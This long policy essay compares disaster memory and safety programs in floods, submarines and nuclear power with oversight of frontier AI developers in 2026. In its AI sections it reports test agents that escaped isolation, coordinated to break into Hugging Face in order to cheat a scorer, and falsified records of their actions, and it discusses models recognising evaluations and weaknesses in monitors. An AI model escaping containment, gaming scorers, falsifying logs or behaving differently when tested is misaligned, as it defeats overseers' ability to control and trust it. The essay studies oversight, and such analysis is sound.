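Without certificates, audits or boards, memory of a disaster can fade after about a generation. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in the Vltava basin, in what is now the Czech Republic. Seven extreme floods struck in that time. For about a generation after each one, people founded new settlements in safer places, but the next generation built closer to the river again. The study concludes that memory of a flood depends on living witnesses.

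Other causes may have contributed. Later settlers may have found the best high ground already taken, or judged that good soil and a mill were worth the risk. But the timing is similar to that in SUBSAFE, where complacency was evident after about two decades.

When the yearly risk of an extreme flood is 1 per cent, most thirty-year periods pass without one, so a community that stays cautious for only a generation after a flood will usually have lost that caution before the next one.

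Tsunamis nearly wiped out the hamlet of Aneyoshi, on Japan's north-eastern coast, in 1896 and again in 1933. After the second, the survivors moved uphill and put up a stone carved with a warning to their descendants not to build below it. The descendants obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their houses.

Aneyoshi is famous because the stone worked there. Hundreds of other stones stand along the same coast, but many towns below them grew back on low ground. Unlike an ordinary memorial, Aneyoshi's stone carried an instruction and stood where people had to decide whether to build. Living uphill was also easier for a tiny hamlet than for a fishing port, where people would have to travel farther to the harbor every working day.

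### Preparing for the last disaster

Japan holds a national Disaster Prevention Day every 1 September, the anniversary of the 1923 earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo. Officials and residents across the country take part in emergency drills, which stay on the calendar even in quiet years. The day's effect on behaviour is uncertain because there is no similar country without such a day to compare with Japan.

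The city of Kamaishi provides more direct evidence about rehearsal, both for and against it. Its schools had taught children to run for high ground without waiting for instructions, and nearly all of its roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived the 2011 tsunami. But in the Unosumai district, residents had held a tsunami drill on 3 March 2011, the anniversary of the 1933 tsunami. For convenience, they gathered at a local disaster prevention centre that was not an official tsunami refuge. When the tsunami struck eight days later, many people went there again, and more than a hundred died.

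The children had learned a principle that applied to a wave of any height, while the adults had practised going to a particular building. Commemoration is dangerous when it focuses people on the details of one event, such as how high the water came last time. SUBSAFE has a similar weakness because it covers flooding but not fires like the one aboard Bonefish. The Navy accepts this limit because a narrow program is easier to enforce, and other programs deal with fire, weapons and reactors. This approach works only if somebody checks for hazards that no program covers.

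Near misses can widen what people learn. Sullivan argued in his lecture that a disaster usually needs several failures in a row, so investigators who fix only the last one leave four or five others in place. Studying accidents in other industries helps too. Staff at Naval Reactors, for example, study the Challenger disaster. Submarine engineers cannot apply its lessons by checking for O-rings, so they have to ask which of their own familiar faults they have stopped worrying about.

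## Standing safety duties in AI law and company policy

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have had no disaster like the loss of the submarine Thresher to teach their staff about. The nearest thing they have had to a disaster investigation followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

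### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for danger, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many agents had received impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

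The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, though all on a small scale. Unlike air crash investigators, who can usually trust the flight recorder, people investigating AI agents first have to check whether the agents edited the records.

The three investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice to clarify questions and look at more data. If each investigator had read messages for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent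 at all* (2026).

METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators were allowed to say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported that it had not, apart from removals noted in the text. OpenAI also set the scope, which left out earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. A National Transportation Safety Board crash investigation would also cover remedies.

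Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their conclusions. The Board's crash investigators have less reason to worry about offending an airline, because the airline cannot decide whether to let them in.

METR has since proposed a fuller kind of investigation. According to The Decoder, investigators would trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR is now investigating similar incidents at Anthropic, whose models broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

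### Laws and promises in December 2026

Some of the safeguards that other industries use now exist for frontier developers, but many of them rest on a company's word.

| Mechanism | Instrument | Legal force | Who can end it, or when it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | California's SB 53 | State law, in force | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| Reporting | New York's RAISE Act | State law, from January 2027 | New York's legislature, or Congress |
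| Reporting and inspection | European Union's AI Act | Law, with a voluntary code of practice | EU lawmakers |
| Audit | Illinois's SB 315 | State law | Illinois's legislature, or Congress |
| Audit | Federal draft of June 2026 | Proposal | After three years, unless Congress renewed it |
| Government testing | Agreements with US and UK institutes | Voluntary | The developer or the government |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | Company promise, backed by contract | No law obliges Anthropic to continue |
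| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors | Company promise, backed by contract | Apollo's work after four months, Transluce's first phase after six weeks |
| Fresh justification | Risk reports, safety cases and scaling policies | Mostly company policy | The company |
| General pledge | White House accord | Voluntary | Any company that signed |

### Reporting to the state

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must also publish its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a new model. The law protects certain employees who report problems.

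Two of the duties resemble those of nuclear operators. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, as Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. The summary is due even after an uneventful quarter. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these incidents include loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards.

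An AI developer, like a nuclear operator, can report only what its staff notice. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The amendment would address the conditions in which the Hugging Face attack began. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes the request as a surprising reversal.

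According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the reports are exempt from public records requests, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The exemption protects trade secrets and may make developers more candid. But outside researchers cannot search the reports for precursors to accidents, so the state would need its own analysts to do this.

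Nobody has yet announced a penalty under the law. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, and OpenAI said it had complied. The Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

On 16 November California did sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company told the Attorney General it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check which of these cases OpenAI had already reported under SB 53.

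California's suit, on which no court has yet ruled, seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control once, the total would be about $200,000 for each defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI, although a court could count violations differently. An order to change OpenAI's testing practices would matter more. The company's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

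New York's RAISE Act, which built on California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News, so it is still untested.

### Audits and the federal bill

In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Auditors can establish more when they have more access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

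Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", or ritual compliance. They suggest a body to oversee the auditors, as American accounting firms have, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Several contributors belong to organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies and would probably gain work if developers adopted the paper's advice. This makes their warnings about poor audits more persuasive, because strict standards would bind those organisations too.

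Congress could replace the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, as would a freeze on states' power to regulate AI development.

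An expiry date makes legislators look at the law again, but it also means that the duties end if they do nothing. Suppose that each renewal has a 30 per cent chance of failing. The duties would need six renewals to last twenty years, and the chance of getting all six is

(1 − 0.3)^6 = 0.12

or 12 per cent. That is no better than a budget line with a 10 per cent chance of cancellation every year. One feature of the draft might improve the odds. Since the freeze on state laws would lapse at the same time, companies that wanted to keep the states out would have a reason to support renewing their own duties.

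The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a change that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which makes that version more likely to advance.

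Companies argue that they need one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state action. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

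The President cannot repeal a state law, but he can make it harder for the state to keep. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department and Elon Musk's xAI then sued Colorado over its AI law. The state replaced the law before any court ruled, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says the new version removes many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

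### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models before and after release. They have skilled staff and no commercial stake in the results, but they need developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with both as voluntary. In early May 2026, after the preview of a powerful Anthropic model raised fears about hacking, the White House considered requiring government clearance before some releases, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. By the end of September, the White House had accepted voluntary pledges instead.

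Taxpayers fund these testers, so their budgets depend on the kind of yearly votes that shrank pandemic preparedness. The June draft would establish the American center in law and give it $300 million over three years. Until Congress passes such a law, a future administration could shrink the center without repealing any statute.

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, among other ways. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model directly or through outside experts, and order a model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.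 But the Act sets no minimum number of inspections, so the Commission could stop inspecting after a few years without incidents and break no rule.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

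The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people it had spoken to, that both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They feared evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

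Anthropic has since given six METR employees desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

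Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the six independent evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, just as a nuclear plant cannot send away its resident inspectors.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, raises a different problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, so Accenture could lose far more than the evaluation contract if it published a damaging report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from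 going rogue*).

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November and linked them to the White House accord. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests, with a follow-up planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

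These studies are useful but fall short of Altman's promise. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The assessors have no access to the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, and Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI says METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

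Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three staff members for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, the firings give other employees a reason to say less to evaluators. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues.

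The embedded evaluators have so far worked only during months of intense public attention. The arrangement will face a harder test if several years pass without another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, because the companies may then want the evaluators to leave.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Companies' own risk reports and safety cases are the closest AI equivalent to a periodic safety review. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. OpenAI has agreed to show Transluce some of the documents behind its safety cases. At both companies, the people who write the safety justification work for the people who decide whether it is good enough. SB 53 requires developers to publish some of this material, but not to get anyone's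 approval.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how such a promise can weaken. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised not to release a model it found too dangerous until it had adequate safeguards. It also sorted models into safety levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections before it had described the detailed warning tests for level 4 that its 2023 policy had promised. It had described the abilities that would call for level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but had not highlighted it in the main list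 of revisions.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, and that it wanted to avoid slowing development. Transformer, which covers AI policy, called the change "the end of voluntary pauses". The argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead.

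Both readings have some merit. A pause by one company may do little for public safety if the others continue. But under the new rule, Anthropic would pause only when it has the least to lose by stopping. The pledge no longer applies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. The original promise had lasted less than two and a half years, and the company could change it without anyone else's consent.

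When a large developer materially changes its safety framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This makes such changes harder to hide, but the new version can still be weaker than the old one.

A company may find it harder to abandon a promise it made to a government official. When OpenAI restructured, it made commitments to state attorneys general about who would control its safety decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's nonprofit, which kept control of those decisions, is therefore accountable for the Hugging Face incident.

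An agreement among rivals would more directly address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. On 4 September 2026, the state lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development that outsiders would verify. Eight days later, Amodei also called for the industry to slow down.

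## Which mechanisms suit a technology that keeps changing

A slower pace of AI development would make the older safeguards easier to copy, because engineers, regulators and naval officers designed most of them for machines that change little between inspections. The designers also relied on other conditions, which few people thought to state because their industries usually met them. Frontier AI meets several of these conditions poorly.

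### Conditions behind the older safeguards

Someone reviewing a dam can compare it with the original drawings, and a submarine engineer can look up what metal a pipe contains. An AI developer can change a model between an evaluator's visits, sometimes without giving it a new name. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and found it better at hacking than the version it had tested before. The newer version completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had finished until then, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

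Companies that build products on another firm's model may not notice when that model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which concerns fairness audits, argues that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model. It advises these companies to use a fixed version where the provider offers one and to record which model answered each request. It also advises them to start a new audit when the provider announces that it is retiring a model or redirecting requests to another.

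The NRC can rank precursors because engineers already know how reactor accidents unfold. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring. AI systems fail in more diffuse ways, and it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe AI failures that look like ordinary work. An AI agent may store misleading content in its memory and act on it in a later session. Staff may still have to approve a system's recommendations after losing the time or evidence to check them. The paper offers a framework and does not measure how common these problems are. Older industries did not know all their failure paths either. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, faced a combination of faults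 that their training had not covered. But those industries had far more operating experience to draw on.

Inspectors also need to understand what they inspect. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier systems mainly by building them, so expertise accumulates inside the companies and outsiders fall further behind every year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for hope. It reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. An outsider can find a weakness in one system without knowing everything the developer knows, but does need access. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not question the model involved.

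Commercial pressure is much stronger in AI than at Naval Reactors, which has one customer and no rivals. Barkett and colleagues see a closer parallel to AI in the Boeing 737 MAX. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified the 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would spare airlines expensive simulator training. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data led to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

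Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled some of its own engineers. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies similarly certify themselves, because they write, run and enforce the evaluations meant to restrain them. The laws and embedded evaluators of 2026 have only begun to change this.

The older safeguards also improved through accidents that people survived and could study. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or too obscure for investigators to explain. AI developers may therefore have to learn most of what they need to know from small incidents.

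### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, which behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI model can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could do this, using 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Two of the researchers work at AISI. Each model's score was roughly the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest.

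The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure what models can do when prompted, not how often they wonder unprompted whether they are being tested or change their behaviour as a result. There is some evidence that models do wonder. The researchers cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which one of its models voiced such suspicions rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. A model that suspects a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

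Suppose evaluators run 3,000 tests and the model does nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, the risk per task is probably below 0.1 per cent. But if the model recognised four-fifths of the tests and behaved well only for that reason, just 600 count, and the upper limit on the risk rises to 0.5 per cent. If it recognised them all, even a million clean tests would provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use. The evaluators would not know which case applied.

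Evaluators can reduce the problem by measuring how recognisable each test is and publishing that measurement with the result. They can also rely less on separate tests and more on records of real work. A developer's monitoring system records its agents' everyday activity, so an outsider can check how much of that activity it covers and whether anyone follows up on its alarms.

### How often to look

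AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its hacking tasks, then finds the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed better than even that trend predicted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the tasks that models can reliably complete, down from an earlier figure of seven months.

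If the length doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

A quantity that doubles every four months grows 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times between half-yearly reviews and 2^3 = 8 times between yearly audits. The table shows how much this growth depends on the doubling time.

| Time between reviews | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 8 months |
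|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 5.9 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 34 times | 8 times |

If a model can complete an hour-long task at one yearly audit, its successor would be able to complete a task that takes a full working day at the next. Over the ten years between French reactor reviews, the same growth rate would multiply the length of the tasks a model can complete by about a billion. That figure is not credible, so an AI regulator cannot plan ten years ahead by extending today's trend.

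The trend is uncertain. AISI says its curve is imperfect and is not a prediction. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them. AISI also limits the computation a model may use on each task, which leads it to understate what models can do. An eightfold increase in task length also does not mean eight times the danger. Still, a safety argument for an agent that works alone for an hour may not hold for one that works all day, because the second has more time to find a way round its restrictions.

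Reviews also take time. If an auditor publishes three months after taking the measurements, the task length has already grown by a factor of 1.7. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

A regulator could also require a review when a model's capabilities or permissions change. If a sudden improvement is equally likely at any time of year, a yearly audit will catch it six months late on average. A rule could instead require a new review when the measured length of tasks that models can complete has doubled since the last review, when a model first passes a test for a dangerous capability that every earlier model failed, or when agents get new permissions, such as internet access.

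Fixed dates are still necessary because a capability trigger works only if somebody takes the measurement, and a developer that controls the measurement can postpone it. A test that models already pass almost every time also cannot show another doubling, and AISI's hacking tasks are close to that point. The rule should also require a review when a test becomes too easy, and set a deadline for the next review regardless of the measurements.

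Too many triggers could also make reviewers complacent. If a developer updated its model every week and each update triggered a full review, reviewers would do 52 a year and find nothing wrong in most of them. Like baggage screeners who rarely see a weapon, they might stop expecting to find anything. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the check to the speed of change, with automatic monitoring of software that changes daily, targeted reviews after major releases or incidents, and periodic reviews of things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

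*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for auditors inside companies. It treats yearly audits as the professional baseline for high-risk areas but warns that findings at AI developers go out of date before auditors can return. Automatic auditing keeps up better, but companies have to pay for it in advance and their audit teams often lack the skills to do it. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

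The people who check AI systems also have more to read. Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code to its systems each day as in 2024, and that its model Claude wrote most of it. If engineers spent the same number of hours reviewing code as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Anthropic now also has Claude review every proposed change. It tested this on past incidents affecting its website and estimated that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Automatic review is clearly worth having, but by that estimate it would have missed about two-thirds of those bugs.

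### Reasons for optimism

Institutions in quiet periods usually have too few events to learn from, but frontier developers had plenty in 2026. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI alone reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The whole American reactor fleet produced ten precursors in 2024. Chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 80 up or down by about nine. If a year of similar testing produced only 40 cases, the developer could be fairly confident that something had improved, while a fall from ten to five could easily be luck.

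Judging how dangerous each case was would be harder, because nobody has a model of AI accidents like the NRC's computer models of nuclear plants. Analysts could begin by counting the safeguards that still stood between the agent and serious harm. An agent that tries a forbidden website and fails is much less worrying than one that has already escaped its isolation without setting off an alarm.

The count is useful only if companies keep reporting honestly, and California has now used OpenAI's own figure against it in court. Other developers may respond by defining loss of control more narrowly. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault system like the one for American pilots. Such a system could protect staff who report lapses while still letting the state prosecute companies for the harm they cause.

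Tests of AI are also easy to repeat. AISI gave the newer Mythos Preview ten attempts at each of its two simulated network attacks, and the model succeeded six times at one and three times at the other. A nuclear plant with one graded exercise every two years would need twenty years to collect ten results. Ten attempts is still a small sample, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, but evaluators can run hundreds and repeat them after every update. Identical copies of a model should also behave alike in the same conditions, whereas one reactor crew's good drill is weak evidence of how the next shift would perform.

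Reactor owners watch one another because they share the cost of one another's accidents. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so they could do the same, and an accident at one could bring restrictions on all of them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluators.

Competition may still outweigh that common interest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages companies to release less mature systems sooner. Developers that inspect one another might likewise feel safe enough to speed up, so outsiders would still need to set a minimum standard.

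### Reasons for doubt

Barkett and colleagues doubt that AI developers' current safeguards protect as well as they seem to, because NASA drifted towards disaster while following its own procedures. They identify four causes of drift in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX cases: pressure to produce, confidence drawn from past success, information that does not reach the people who need it, and weakening outside oversight. They find signs of all four in AI companies. For example, each model a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter checks on the next.

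These three cases were chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so they show how drift happens but not how often it ends in an accident. The evidence about AI companies is consistent with drift but does not prove it, because the departures of safety researchers and the repeated revisions of company policies could also mean that companies are learning.

They propose distinguishing learning from drifting standards by checking whether a company changes its policies in response to new safety information or to competitors. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause looks like drift by this test because it was a response to competition. But one revision proves little, and nobody has yet applied the test to all the revisions at every company.

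Barkett and colleagues still recommend older mechanisms, similar to those at Naval Reactors and in SUBSAFE. They want developers to answer safety objections in writing, and to advance a release to each new stage only with positive evidence that doing so is safe. They also want the authority to halt a release to lie outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars in this literature often warn that AI is software that is hard to monitor, changes unusually fast and comes mainly from private companies. They also find much less agreement about its dangers than there was about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. But Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because we can learn from why it would fail. Proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency face heavy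 criticism in this literature, while studies of domestic safety regulation, on matters such as inspection, liability and incident reporting, were fairly optimistic.

Some people who follow AI safety closely object more bluntly to copying high-reliability organisations. Aviation can rely on checklists because engineers understand aircraft well, they argue, whereas AI researchers often cannot say in advance what a checklist should contain. They also warn that if a company adopts expensive practices that do not fit its work, its staff will follow them only for show and get used to cutting corners. They still see value in reporting mistakes without blame and in making sure that junior people can contradict senior ones, neither of which requires understanding how a model works. Time may be a bigger obstacle, since one American hospital group that reported large improvements from such methods needed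 most of a decade to achieve them.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, disagree that AI is so unusual. They argue that accidents come from how people, machines and incentives interact, and can happen even when every part works as intended. In one well-known case, a health-care system used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had spent less on care for the same conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. This happened even though its designers had worried about bias. An auditor who tested only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have missed the problem.

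Kroll and colleagues reject discussion of catastrophes from hypothetical future AI, so their confidence applies mainly to systems already in use. They agree with the blunter critics about ritual and warn against audits and documentation that nobody has shown to reduce accidents. A developer that adopts a mechanism should therefore check whether it finds faults, for example by planting some.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* sorts eleven failures in other industries into three types: institutional failures, where executives do not commit to following the rules; procedural failures, where daily practice does not match official policy; and performance failures, where a person or machine does not carry out a set process. A checklist may prevent some performance failures by catching a missed step, but it will not make executives take safety seriously.

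### Rules that outlast the alarm

If AI remains dangerous for decades, the rules that lawmakers adopt after the incidents of 2026 will have to work long after most people have forgotten those incidents. Hatz notes that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider proposals that would normally have seemed extreme, including international control of nuclear technology. The proposals failed as the Cold War began. Governments are open to such proposals only briefly, so lawmakers should use the present period to pass the measures that would be hardest to pass in a calm year.

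Agreement among experts can also fade. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recounts that in the 1970s genetic researchers voluntarily halted certain experiments, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming them. Laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations, and some other researchers had known about it. When scientists then called for another pause, many leading colleagues disagreed. An accord among AI companies could likewise weaken as new firms and managers arrive.

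Vermeer also found that governments control physical things more easily than knowledge. American export rules failed to stop the spread of encryption software, whereas efforts against nuclear weapons concentrated on fissile material, tests and missiles. The nearest equivalents for AI are the chips and data centres that developers need. Inspectors can find a data centre but cannot easily trace a copied model.

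Lawmakers should therefore write into law the rules that companies and future governments will most want to weaken. These include the inspectors' right to enter without the developer's consent, a minimum number of reviews each year, and a levy on developers to pay for inspections and reviews. Staff also need legal protection when they talk to inspectors. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and to a government body if other safeguards fail. This will work better if the law names that body. The law could also require a year's public notice before anyone reduces the number of reviews.

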